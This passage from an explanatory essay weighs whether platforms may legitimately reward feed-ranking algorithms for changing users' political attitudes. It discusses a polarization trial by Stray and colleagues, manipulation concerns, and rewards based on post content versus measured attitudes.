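| EU duties to assess and reduce risk | Limit the policy, without a fixed number | Their feed changes if the platform acts |
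| Ending the use of viewing time at TikTok | Reward | Their feed changes |
| Opt-outs in the EU, Australia and on Instagram | Let users leave | None, unless a parent sets the default |

### Is it legitimate to shift political attitudes?

Measures that change everyone's feed are harder to defend when the goal is political. If a platform rewards its ranking policy for making Democrats and Republicans feel warmer towards each other, it is trying to change what people think of their opponents, usually without asking them. Critics can reasonably call this manipulation, even if the result is pleasant. Some hostility may also be justified. A person whose rights the other party wants to remove has a reason to feel cold towards it, and a feed that softened this feeling would favour that party. Whoever controls the reward could also later use it to promote a different attitude.

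This kind of suspicion already affects regulation. A few days before the February findings against TikTok, a US House committee published a report accusing the Commission of a decade-long campaign to censor the global internet, according to Computer Weekly. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, instead accused platforms of using recommenders to manipulate users' free choice.

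Stray and colleagues, whose trial slightly reduced affective polarization, accept that their work raises serious ethical and political questions. They say they aim to make destructive conflict constructive, not to eliminate conflict or enforce agreement. They draw on conflict resolution practice and on agonistic theories of democracy, which treat open disagreement as a normal part of politics so long as opponents accept each other as legitimate. On this view, a successful feed would leave people arguing about taxes or abortion as much as before, but with less contempt for those who disagree.

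The reply is convincing as a statement of aims, but the trial's measures fit those aims only loosely. A feeling thermometer gives the same reading whether people argue more constructively or care less about politics. Empathy with the other side and support for partisan violence are closer to the aim, but the trial did not detectably change either. Stray and colleagues also acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence that affective polarization leads to political violence or weakens support for democratic norms. If those scholars are right, the case for shifting these feelings without users' consent is much weaker.

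Defenders of such rankings can answer that engagement ranking is not neutral either. Stray and colleagues cite research in which posts attracted more engagement when they were sensational, moralising, toxic or hostile to the other side. A field experiment supports a causal link between toxicity and engagement. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed moved opinions on current issues in a conservative direction. Even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. Since any order of posts may influence people, a platform cannot avoid the problem by refusing to choose a social goal.

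This answer refutes the claim that the existing feed leaves people alone, but it does not justify every alternative. A policy that affects attitudes as a side effect differs from one rewarded for changing them, because training will favor whatever changes them most in the second case. The objection is therefore much stronger against a reward based on users' measured attitudes than against one based on the content of posts. A ranker penalized for showing threats and insults can earn its full reward even if nobody's opinion of the other party changes. The platform could also publish the weight it gives to hostile posts and let users turn off that part of the ranking.
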